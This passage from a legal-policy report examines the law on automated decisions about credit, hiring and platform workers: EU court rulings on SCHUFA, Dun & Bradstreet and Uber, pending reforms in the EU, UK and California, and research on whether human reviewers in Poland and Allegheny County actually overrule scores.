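The reasoning carries over fairly directly to hiring, with an employer in place of the bank and a company that scores job applicants in place of SCHUFA. The judgment concerns credit agencies, but Article 22 applies to significant decisions of any kind, and an employer that almost always rejects low scorers draws on the score as strongly as the German banks did. The scoring company could then need its own exception, and could have to offer the safeguards in Article 22(3) and answer applicants who ask about the logic.

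SCHUFA was plainly a controller, because it kept its own records and decided how to use them, but many hiring vendors say they are only "processors", the GDPR term for companies that handle personal data on someone else's instructions. If so, the employer is the controller and has to answer the applicant, so it needs a contract that obliges the vendor to tell it how the score works. A vendor that decides for itself how to use applicants' data, for example by pooling data from many employers to build its own profiles, looks much more like SCHUFA.

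It is also hard to say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". Suppose a vendor gives 500 applicants a score below 50 and the employer rejects 490 of them. That 98% rejection rate resembles the pattern among the German banks, but the recruiter may be following the score, or she may be reading every application and finding that the low scorers are weak. To find out which, somebody has to look at how she handles each file, especially when the score is wrong.

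The answer may also differ between candidates in a single recruitment round. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 50 and chooses carefully among them, it draws strongly on the score when it rejects the others early, but much less when it decides between the people it interviews. The ICO reached a similar conclusion about the British manager who only glanced at his red candidates.

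A vendor might try to protect itself by telling employers in the contract to treat the score as one factor among many. This would help only if employers complied, since the Court's test concerns what the customer does with the score.

### A phone contract at ten euros a month

The second case began with an even smaller transaction, a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. An Austrian phone company refused the customer because her credit standing was insufficient. It had relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a specialist in such assessments, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

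An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR because it had neither given the customer meaningful information about the logic involved nor sufficiently explained why it couldn't. That decision was final, but the customer still had to have it enforced. The enforcing court did not know what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice, which answered on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22.

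The Court of Justice held that the controller must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data the controller used and how. It suggested that the controller could tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. The Court presented this counterfactual explanation as one appropriate method but did not require it.

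Sending the customer the algorithm would not be enough, because it isn't a concise and intelligible enough explanation. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a formula with 40 weighted inputs, she would have had more information than almost any credit applicant gets, but she might still not have known which entry in her file counted against her. A letter stating that the company considers "payment history and address" would be easy to read, but it would leave out how those facts affected her score. The company could give a useful answer by, for example, listing the records it used, telling her that two late payments lowered her score the most, and adding that she would have passed without the more recent one.

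The judgment largely vindicates Selbst and Powles. The Court tied the content of the explanation to its purpose of enabling the person to understand and challenge the decision. It also based the duty on Article 15(1)(h), so it didn't matter that the word "explanation" appears only in a recital. Wachter and her colleagues had argued that Article 15 covers only a system's general functioning. After the judgment, a controller has to explain how it used the person's data to reach the result.

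The Court's standard would have helped Catherine Taylor, because an explanation of which records the company used would have shown her the drug charges wrongly listed in her file. The standard would do less for an applicant whose data are correct but whose score rests on a wrong assumption about what makes a good employee. That applicant would learn that the tool lowered her score for changing jobs often, but not whether people who change jobs often do worse work. Vredenburgh's right to an explanation would also require the employer to defend the rule, which the Court's standard does not.

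### When the controller claims a trade secret

SCHUFA had refused OQ's request partly by citing trade secrets, and companies that sell hiring tools will probably do the same. Their worry is somewhat reasonable, because a rival could copy a formula and candidates who knew every weight could tailor their answers to it.

The Court of Justice ruled that a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or protected data about other people, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court instead of deciding for itself what to withhold. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law can't replace this weighing with a general rule that denies access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

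This means that a company can no longer answer a rejected applicant just by saying that its algorithm is confidential. She may still have a long wait, because she has to complain or sue, and argue for access to something she hasn't seen. The official who balances the competing interests also needs to understand the tool well enough to know which details are sensitive and which she needs to challenge the result. Few people would go through this over a phone contract at €10 a month, and someone applying for several jobs at once may decide to spend her time on the next application instead.

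### What the judgments leave unclear

The two judgments are harder to combine than they first appear when one company calculates the score and another sets the pass mark. In the hypothetical hiring tool, the vendor calculates a score of 58 and the employer sets the pass mark at 65. The vendor can explain how it calculated the 58, but to tell the applicant that 57.5 on the game would have been enough, it also needs the pass mark, which the employer may have changed since the last intake. SCHUFA treats the score as the decision, but the applicant cares about the rejection, and explaining that fully requires information from both companies. The judgments do not specify how the companies should divide this work.

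The Court also did not say how many counterfactuals a controller should give, or which ones, so a company can leave out any that would embarrass it. The requirement to describe what the company "actually applied" should rule out invented ones, but the applicant has no obvious way to check.

A larger gap concerns decisions in which a person takes part. Article 15(1)(h) requires information about the logic "at least" in the cases that Article 22 covers, and it is uncertain how far the duty extends beyond them. An employer that adds a conscientious reviewer may therefore no longer have to explain the score, even if it influenced the reviewer. Human review and explanation are thus partial substitutes in law, although the applicant might well need both. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation for some of these decisions.

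The law is also unclear for simple hiring software. In the ICO's view, rejecting an applicant for failing a yes/no question is not a decision under British law. The EU's Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", which implies that it also covers some decisions made without profiling, and the Court's broad reading of "decision" supports this reading. But neither credit case involved a fixed yes/no rule, so an applicant rejected under one can't be sure that Article 22 protects her.

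### Orders and fines since the judgments

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and sends the dispute back to the national judges. Rijo reports that in May 2025, three months after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, an Austrian court applied the new standard and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that met it. Such an order gets the person an explanation, which she must still use to get the decision changed.

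In the largest penalty so far, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 on 17 August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked. The authority found that Uber had violated the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them.

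The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber calls it disproportionate and says its policies include human reviews. The company has appealed, so a court may reduce or cancel the fine.

The case also shows how slow enforcement can be. *Automated decisions* (2026), an account by the French data protection authority (CNIL), says a human rights group filed the original complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The conduct lasted from 2018 to 2022, and the EDPB notes that Uber has stopped it. A driver the software blocked in 2018 waited eight years for a regulator to rule that this was unlawful. The threat of such a fine may still protect other workers, because it gives employers a reason to check their systems before anyone complains.

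### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

While courts and regulators were giving Article 22 more force, the European Commission proposed to change it. In November 2025 it published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that it presented as simplification. The UK, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, had already decided to loosen its own version of the article.

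The Commission's text would replace the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision with a list of when such decisions are allowed. The list contains the same three grounds as now: a contract, a law or explicit consent. Solely automated decisions would be lawful "only" on those grounds, so all others would remain forbidden. Article 22 would read more like a permission, but that alone might change little.

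The amendment to the contract ground is more important. Under the proposal, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, the firm with 30 applicants would struggle to show that it needs software to reject them, because the manager could read the CVs. Under the Commission's text, applicants could no longer rely on that argument. The firm would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract, but nearly every employer has to choose between candidates somehow, so it is unclear how many employers this requirement would exclude.

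The change has some merit. "Necessary" is a vague standard, and companies unsure how a court will apply it may add a human who approves everything, which helps nobody. Applicants would also keep the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. But they would have to rely on those rights more often, and the rights help only people who know about the decision and have time to challenge it.

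Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, initially opposed this. A compromise text that the Council's presidency circulated in February 2026 appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that welcomed the deletion. The German news site Netzpolitik, which published the draft, also reported the deletion in *Datenschutz-Reform*. It said the Commission wanted to allow fully automated decisions that the GDPR now prohibits, which is a little too simple because the GDPR already allows them under the three exceptions.

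The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but it is less clear what that position does with Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, written for a privacy professionals' association, covers the main changes to the GDPR without mentioning automated decisions. The summary by SCL, an association for technology lawyers, doesn't mention them either. This is mild evidence that the Council kept the February deletion, because then there would be no change to report. But a short summary can also omit a change that its author thinks is minor, and neither account confirms that Article 22 would stay as it is.

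Other parts of the package could affect these rights without changing Article 22. The Commission wanted to make it easier for companies to refuse requests for access to personal data, including requests under Article 15(1)(h). *Datenschutz-Reform* reports that the February draft let companies refuse only people who send large numbers of nearly identical requests solely to harm the company. SCL notes that the October position would still simplify matters for companies that receive unfounded or excessive requests. The details matter to a rejected applicant who sends the same request to 20 employers because she suspects they all use the same tool.

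The rights also depend on what counts as personal data. White and SCL both say that the Council kept the current definition and added a provision on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* relays a more worrying account from the Austrian privacy group noyb, in which user IDs and other pseudonyms would regularly fall outside the GDPR. If noyb is right, a vendor that stores scores under candidate numbers might argue that it holds no personal data and owes no explanation. The employer, who knows which number belongs to whom, would find that argument much harder to make.

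The European Parliament had not adopted a position when the Council agreed its own. According to noyb in The Paypers, most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, centre-left members want to keep the current ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. These are general leanings on the package, and members could vote differently on Article 22. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission can begin negotiations only once the Parliament has a position. The prohibition that the Court applied to SCHUFA remains in force until they produce a new law.

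## Drivers dismissed by software, and what counts as real human involvement

A company can avoid the prohibition in Article 22 by giving a person a real part in the decision. The Dutch courts had to consider how much that person must do when four drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters, after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided their case on 4 April 2023, along with two cases in which drivers wanted access to their data, one against Uber and one against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company.

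### From a fraud signal to a closed account

Uber's anti-fraud software applied dozens of rules to drivers' data and flagged suspicious accounts. One rule dealt with cancellation fees, which a driver can receive when a passenger cancels. A driver can abuse these fees by accepting trips he doesn't intend to complete and waiting for the passengers to give up. The rule signalled possible fraud if the ratio of cancelled trips that earned him a fee to completed trips was too high in a given period. An honest driver might have the same ratio if he works outside a busy station, where people often book a car and then take a taxi instead.

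Uber said that flagged accounts then went to a specialised risk team in Kraków. It said the team investigated each signal using internal protocols and its own experience, and could close an account only if two employees agreed, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a law firm's summary of the first ruling in 2021. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the protocols also required staff to look at facts other than the software's output.

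The four drivers received messages saying that Uber had closed their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one message described what the driver had supposedly done.

The district court accepted Uber's account in 2021 and found meaningful human intervention. The procedure looks fairly strong as written. Two people had to look beyond the flag and agree before anyone permanently lost an account.

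### Why the Court of Appeal disagreed

The Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers. It held that Uber had not shown its employees' work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, or how they had influenced the decisions. The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, it also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account.

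The fourth driver lost this part of the case because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account. The court thought the interview made it plausible that a person had really been involved.

The two courts disagreed mostly about proof. The district court accepted a description of the procedure, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the procedure could change a result. The Court of Appeal's approach seems right, because Uber held nearly all the evidence. A driver can't find out who opened his file, how long they spent on it or whether they have ever cleared anyone.

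Uber maintained that the Kraków team's reviews were meaningful, and the court found only that the company hadn't provided enough evidence of this. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that the team did nothing. It also leaves open whether the three drivers committed fraud. The drivers won on how Uber reached its decision, but that didn't in itself give them their jobs back.

An interview with the driver is useful evidence of human involvement, but it would be a poor test by itself. A manager can hold one after making up his mind, and a careful employee may clear a driver using only the trip records. An interview does at least give the reviewer a chance to learn something that isn't in the data, such as that a road was closed on the night of a suspicious detour.

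### Applying the test to a queue of flagged accounts

The Court of Appeal drew on the guidelines of the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch law-journal commentary, that these guidelines require human involvement to be more than symbolic. They require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

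Suppose an employee has to review 240 flagged accounts in an eight-hour shift, which gives her two minutes for each. Her screen shows the rule the driver broke, his ratio of cancelled to completed trips, and two buttons, "confirm" and "clear".

She has formal authority because she can press "clear". But she has much less authority in practice if clearing an account requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval, while confirming the flag takes one click. The same is true if her manager criticises her for every cleared driver who turns out to be a cheat but never asks about the honest drivers she removed.

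To be competent, the reviewer needs to understand what the rule measures and when it goes wrong. She should know, for example, that drivers at stations get more cancellations. If she works in another country, she may need training to learn this.

The hardest requirement for her to meet is to consider all the relevant data, which probably include the trip records, the driver's messages to passengers and his explanation. She can't read all that in two minutes, even if she has access to it. The test doesn't set a minimum time, but a company that gives its reviewers too little time to read the evidence can hardly claim that they considered it.

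Adding a second reviewer, as Uber did, may help less than it seems. Suppose 20 of the 240 flags are wrong and each reviewer alone would catch half of the mistakes. If the reviewers miss mistakes independently of each other, about 5 wrong flags will get past both. But if they look at the same two numbers and overlook the same things, 10 will get through, as many as with one reviewer.

It is also hard to tell from her decisions whether she is doing her job. In this example, 220 of the flags are correct, so a perfect reviewer would confirm about 92% of all flags. If she confirms 98%, she may be inattentive, or the software may have been unusually accurate that week. The company could find out by mixing in some flags that it knows are wrong, or by having someone recheck a sample without time pressure. Either check would also give a court the sort of evidence that Uber didn't provide.

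The same test applies to a recruiter who reviews low-scoring applicants, and she can pass it even if she rejects nearly everyone.

### What Uber and Ola had to disclose

The Court of Appeal found that Uber had made three of the decisions by software alone, so those drivers were entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. The court required Uber to disclose the factors it had considered and their weights at an aggregate level. The Ola ruling, as quoted by Metikoš, also required the information to be complete enough for the person to understand the reasons for the decision. Almost two years later, the Court of Justice took a similar view in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

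Both companies objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The court replied that they could protect their secrets by giving partial information, so a complete refusal was neither necessary nor proportionate.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) point out that a March 2021 judgment against Ola was the first in the Netherlands to recognise a right to the logic behind a fully automated decision. On appeal, Ola also had to provide information about the "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles it used when allocating work.

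The 2023 rulings covered more than dismissals. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, lists assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers among the processes that the court treated as automated decisions. A single fare may differ by only a few pence, but Uber's pricing system applies to every passenger a driver carries, and the court reasoned that these decisions together determine the driver's income. WIE International, a Dutch foundation, has also brought a collective claim against Uber under Article 22 over pay and ride allocation.

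Metikoš welcomes the duty to explain but criticises the court for limiting it to decisions that software makes alone. The court relied partly on the English and French versions of Article 15(1)(h), which he argues can equally be read more broadly. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority had ordered a company to provide such information even though its decision wasn't fully automated. If the Dutch court is right, the driver whom Uber interviewed loses his claim to an explanation of the flag, even if the flag was the reason for the interview.

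### Whether Uber complied

Uber responded to the order by giving the drivers more information about its human reviews, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as little more than symbolic. On 5 October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had still told two of the drivers nothing about the automated flags that triggered those reviews. Uber had also tried to reopen the question of whether the decisions were automated, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the drivers' union ADCU.

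Penalties of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000. The judge refused to cap them because she thought they could give Uber a sufficient incentive to comply. She also suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business model.

Uber did better against a third driver. It had explained the cancellation-fee rule to him, but he wanted to know the exact ratio at which the software would flag him. *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023) reports that the judge accepted Uber's argument that drivers who knew the ratio could commit fraud just below it.

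This is the employers' best argument against full disclosure, but it only justifies withholding the ratio, not the existence of the rule or the trips that counted against the driver. If Uber lists the ten cancellations it considered suspicious, the driver can explain that seven passengers cancelled at the station, and he still won't know how many he could get away with next month. The ruling also came before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, under which a court or data protection authority, rather than Uber, would decide whether the ratio could stay secret.

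The argument is weaker in hiring. An employer doesn't usually mind if applicants learn that they need a particular certificate and then get it. Secrecy makes more sense for a measure that people can improve without becoming better at the job, such as the number of times a CV mentions teamwork. But the fact that people can do this is also a reason to doubt whether the measure should count.

### When the review comes too late

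The Amsterdam drivers challenged permanent closures. The Dutch regulator's 2026 fine against Uber also covered temporary blocks, such as those imposed when the software concluded that a driver had taken an unnecessary detour to inflate the fare. CNIL says no human intervened in these decisions. A person may have looked at the file later, but by then the driver had lost some income.

Uber told Sterling that these blocks were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The regulator disputes the claim about permanent deactivations. The other two points may justify a smaller fine, though even a three-day block may seem long to a driver with rent due. Neither point addresses the objection that somebody should have checked first.

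There is a reasonable case for letting software block a driver before a person reviews the case when passengers might be in danger. If a passenger reports that a driver is drunk, the company shouldn't leave the driver on the road while the report waits in a queue. This argument doesn't apply to a suspicious detour, because the company can recover any overcharge afterwards. Even in urgent cases, the company could have someone on duty to review the block within minutes.

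### The EU's Platform Work Directive

A 2024 EU directive covers people who work through platforms such as Uber, whether they are employees or self-employed. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The rule covers even short suspensions, so it goes further than requiring someone to confirm permanent closures.

Article 10 also deals with some of the problems that the reviewer with 240 accounts would face. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, and these people must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job, which should make them less afraid to clear a driver. Platforms must also evaluate how their automated systems affect workers at least every two years, and must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation.

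Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of decisions that an automated system takes or supports. Because it covers supported decisions, a platform must explain a decision even if a person made it with the help of a score, which fills the gap that Metikoš criticised. A worker can discuss the reasons with a contact person, and the platform must give written reasons for closing an account by the day the closure takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

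Under these rules, the three Amsterdam drivers would have learned what Uber accused them of on the day it closed their accounts, instead of after years in court. The directive doesn't guarantee a hearing before the closure. A human could still make the decision in two minutes, but the platform would have to staff the system properly.

Workers can't rely on most of this yet. A directive generally doesn't create obligations for private companies until a country puts it into national law, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to do so. Progress has been uneven:

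- Germany had published no draft by 28 September 2026, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Three days earlier the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had asked the federal government to present a bill.
- Ireland had begun work on legislation by March, as Arthur Cox's *A Practical Roadmap For Employer Compliance With The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) notes.
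- Hungary had not taken any steps when the law firm CMS wrote its overview, *From gig to guarantee*.

Germany would have to legislate unusually fast to meet the deadline. In *EU Platform Work Directive*, Parekh and Bell advise employers to expect uncertainty about how each country will implement the rules. Drivers for the same platform may therefore have different protection in different countries.

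The directive also leaves out most of the people in this report's main setting, because they don't work through a platform. An office worker whom software marks for redundancy has to rely on the GDPR, as does someone applying for an ordinary job.

### The United Kingdom's looser rule

Several of the drivers in the Amsterdam cases were British, and their union complained in 2023 that the UK government was planning to abolish the protections they had just used. The bill in question never became law, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made a similar change by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D.

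Article 22A puts the idea behind the European test into the legislation. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The article doesn't specify what makes involvement meaningful, but Article 22D allows ministers to decide this by regulation for particular kinds of cases.

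The bigger change affects decisions made without such involvement. Article 22B keeps a prohibition like the EU's mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. Other automated decisions are generally lawful if the organisation provides the safeguards in Article 22C. The organisation must tell people about the decision and enable them to respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

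If Uber closed a British driver's account today under the procedure it used in the Amsterdam case, he could probably no longer win by proving that the reviewers were a formality. But he would have a strong complaint about how Uber communicated the decision. Uber told the four drivers in that case that its decision was final and told three of them almost nothing about the reasons, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to let people respond to a decision and contest it.

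Employers can argue that the new rule is more honest. The old one gave companies a reason to hire people to click "confirm" so that they could claim a human had decided. Now they can admit that software decided and spend that money on reviewing complaints properly. Workers' groups can reply that the reform puts the burden of challenging a decision on the person who has just lost an income. If software wrongly closes 20 accounts and 5 of the drivers complain, even a perfect appeals process leaves 15 mistakes uncorrected. A careful reviewer at the start might have prevented most of the 20.

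Which system works better depends on how good the initial reviewers are, and a company's organisation chart can't show that. The ICO, the British regulator, looks at what reviewers do with each person's case, as its treatment of the manager who only glanced at his red candidates shows. By that standard, an Uber engineer who carefully chose the cancellation ratio would not count as having taken part in closing anyone's account.

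### California's rule for firing and discipline

California has taken a different approach in SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. He had vetoed a broader version in 2025. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers public and private employers that use automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. It doesn't cover hiring.

The law defines an automated decision system as one whose simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, assists or replaces human judgment. This could include software that measures productivity, tracks attendance or collects customer ratings. According to an analysis for employers in the National Law Review, the employer's duties depend on how heavily it relies on the output.

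Suppose a call centre's software gives an employee a performance score of 31 out of 100. If her manager fires her only because of the score, the employer has relied "solely" on the system, which the law prohibits. If the score is the main reason but not the only one, the employer "primarily relies" on it and must have a person corroborate the decision. If the manager had already decided to fire her after a series of complaints and the score merely confirmed his view, these duties probably don't apply.

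The reviewer can corroborate the decision with the data behind the score or other relevant information, such as recordings of her calls, her personnel file or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss her. This test is more specific than the European one because it sets out what the reviewer should look for and what must happen if the evidence isn't there.

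However, the law has a weakness in that it lets the employer choose which evidence to check the score against. Suppose the software gave the employee a score of 31 because customers who disliked her accent rated her badly. A reviewer who checks the score against the same ratings will find that the software added them up correctly. Only someone who listens to the calls is likely to discover that she was good at her job, and an employer in a hurry will probably choose the ratings instead.

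The employer must also send her a written notice when it tells her about the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output, name someone who can answer questions, and tell her that the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights. She can then ask for a meaningful description of her own data that the system used. But because the notice comes with the decision, she has no right under these rules to give her side first. In Amsterdam, the driver who lost differed from the three who won in having had that chance.

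Employers can fairly complain that the law doesn't define "primarily relies". A manager who considers a score, two complaints and a missed deadline may not know which mattered most. The vagueness could also hurt employees, since an employer can avoid the duties to corroborate and notify by claiming that the score was secondary. The law partly addresses this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to show that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This gives employers a reason to keep records and, much as the Amsterdam court did, puts the burden on the side that has the evidence.

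The law specifically excludes gig workers, according to a worker-side article in the National Law Review, so a Californian in the same position as the Amsterdam drivers would probably have no protection under it. This exception is odd, because gig workers are among the people most likely to be managed by software. A union contract can also waive the law's requirements if it does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic discrimination. That exception is easier to defend, since the union can ask for something in return.

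Workers object most strongly to the enforcement rules. An employee can't sue for her own losses under the new law. She has to persuade the state's labor commissioner or a public prosecutor to act, or possibly bring a claim on the state's behalf under California's Private Attorneys General Act. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, about half a week's pay for someone who earns $50,000 a year, and she can't recover lost wages or damages for distress. Prosecutors can seek punitive damages and court orders, which might worry a large employer more, but they are unlikely to take up every wrongful dismissal.

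Employers can reply that individual suits would encourage them to settle weak claims over small defects in a notice. A federal bill, the No Robot Bosses Act, would by contrast let individuals sue for their actual losses or for up to $20,000 per violation, or $40,000 if the violation was wilful or repeated. It has little support in Congress. For now, a Californian who loses her job over a false score may get a letter clearly explaining why, but still have no claim under SB 947 for her lost wages.

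## Officials who could overrule the score in Poland and Pennsylvania

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal wanted evidence that Uber's reviewers could change a result. Companies rarely publish such evidence, but researchers have studied two public programmes in which officials had formal power to overrule a score. In Poland, job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into groups eligible for different kinds of help, and staff changed very few of the results. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline often departed from the score, and were more likely to do so when it was wrong.

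### Three profiles for the unemployed

The Polish software used a questionnaire with 24 questions. It answered eight of them from data the job centre already held, such as age, sex, education and disability. A client counsellor at the centre asked the other 16 in an interview and ticked the answers on a list. The software then added up the points for each answer and used the total to recommend one of three profiles.

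People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help. Those in profile I, whom the software rated most employable, could get less, though this included grants to start a business. People in profile III could use only special programmes, which job centres rarely ran. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, about a third of the unemployed were in this group, and most of them were offered nothing.

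Counsellors could change any profile. They did so in 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 labour ministry letter cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. Jędrzej Niklas, who co-wrote a 2015 report on the scheme for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, gives a similar figure of just under 1% in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Both figures come from the scheme's early period. A later estimate gives only an upper limit of 4%, so the exact share is uncertain, but counsellors clearly accepted nearly every profile.

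They did know that they could change a profile, because 49.3% of them had done it at least once.

### Why counsellors left the profiles alone

In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. The average profiling interview that December took 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. The following year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

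Counsellors had to type a justification only when they disagreed with the software. The software also displayed a warning that it registered every change, and the ministry could inspect these records. Niklas reports that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. The reviewer in the earlier example, who had two minutes for each flagged Uber account, would have faced much the same pressure to agree with the software.

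Counsellors also had little to gain from moving someone out of profile III. Job centres that got more people into work received extra money, which they could pay to staff as bonuses. Poorly paid staff often regarded the bonus as an extra month's salary, according to *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska 2020), a Polish study of why the scheme failed. The bonus made easy clients more attractive than difficult ones. Some counsellors met people in profile II as often as once a week, but people in profile III only twice a year. One told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that it was "a big plus" not to have to take care of the third group.

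Some of the unemployed wanted to be in that group too. Registering at a job centre gave them free health insurance, and 41% of those who registered in the first half of 2019 named this as their main reason. Flaszyńska reports that after copies of the questionnaire began to circulate online, some people gave whatever answers would put them in profile III, so that the job centre would leave them alone. In those cases neither the job centre nor the unemployed person had a reason to correct the false result.

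People who did want help had trouble spotting a mistake. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and the possible answers from unemployed people, because it expected them to cheat, and it refused to publish the formula until a court ruled against it in 2016. One unemployed person who spoke to the researchers did not know the result of the interview or what the profiles were, and so could hardly have pointed out that the counsellor had ticked the wrong box.

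It is also unclear what a correct profile would have been. Internal ministry documents describe officials adjusting the formula to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, and later changing the target to 70% and 15%. A counsellor who could judge whether a woman needed training still couldn't judge whether she belonged in the bottom fifth of the country.

The 0.58% figure understates how much influence the counsellors had, because they also chose the answers. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if a homeless man's problem was that he had no address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if it was that he was dirty. Such choices could affect the score, but the software did not record them as changes to a profile, so nobody could check most of the judgment that counsellors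 exercised.

### How the scheme ended

Counsellors expressed their dissatisfaction in a survey rather than by overriding profiles. When the ministry questioned 327 job centres in 2016, 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office later found that in most of the job centres it inspected, people had trouble understanding some of the profiling questions, which could lead to the wrong profile. Niklas adds that the auditors considered the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III.

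The national ombudsman had meanwhile challenged the scheme before the Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny), arguing that only a statute can determine what personal data the state collects. The Tribunal's judgment, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), struck down the provision that let the minister set the profiling rules by regulation and gave the legislature 12 months to act.

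The Tribunal rejected the ombudsman's argument that the law had to provide a separate appeal against a profile, the point that mattered most to a person given the wrong one. The minister had argued that people could ask for a new profile at any time, and that an appeal body would have to assess a conversation nobody had recorded. The ministry could have solved that problem by recording the answers and letting people see them. The speaker of the lower house had added that profiling was only a technical step, not a final decision about anyone's rights. SCHUFA later lost a case, under different law, in which it made much the same argument about its credit scores.

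Parliament abolished profiling in April 2019, and job centres stopped assigning profiles on 15 June. They can still use a revised version of the questionnaire, but the result no longer limits what help a person can get. Counsellors had been free to correct individual profiles for five years, but this made almost no difference. The scheme ended because an ombudsman, auditors, campaigners and judges objected to it as a whole.

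### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. One model estimates the likelihood that the authorities will remove a child from home, and another the likelihood that somebody will call about the child again. The screener sees a single score from 1 to 20, the highest that either model gives any child in the case. If the removal score is at least 18, the software labels the investigation "mandatory", but the screener can still decide against it with a supervisor's approval.

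Some time after the launch, the county discovered that certain database queries had wrongly returned zero, so the software had calculated some scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores with the right inputs and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen. Most were the same or close. The rest provided a rare natural experiment, since no researcher could ethically give screeners false scores for real children. The data ran from January 2015 to December 2017 and covered 11,802 referrals, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

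Screeners were somewhat less likely to investigate a case when the software had labelled it mandatory by mistake. They still investigated 57% of those cases, compared with 66% of all cases labelled mandatory.

The screeners were much better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Cases that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the screener saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

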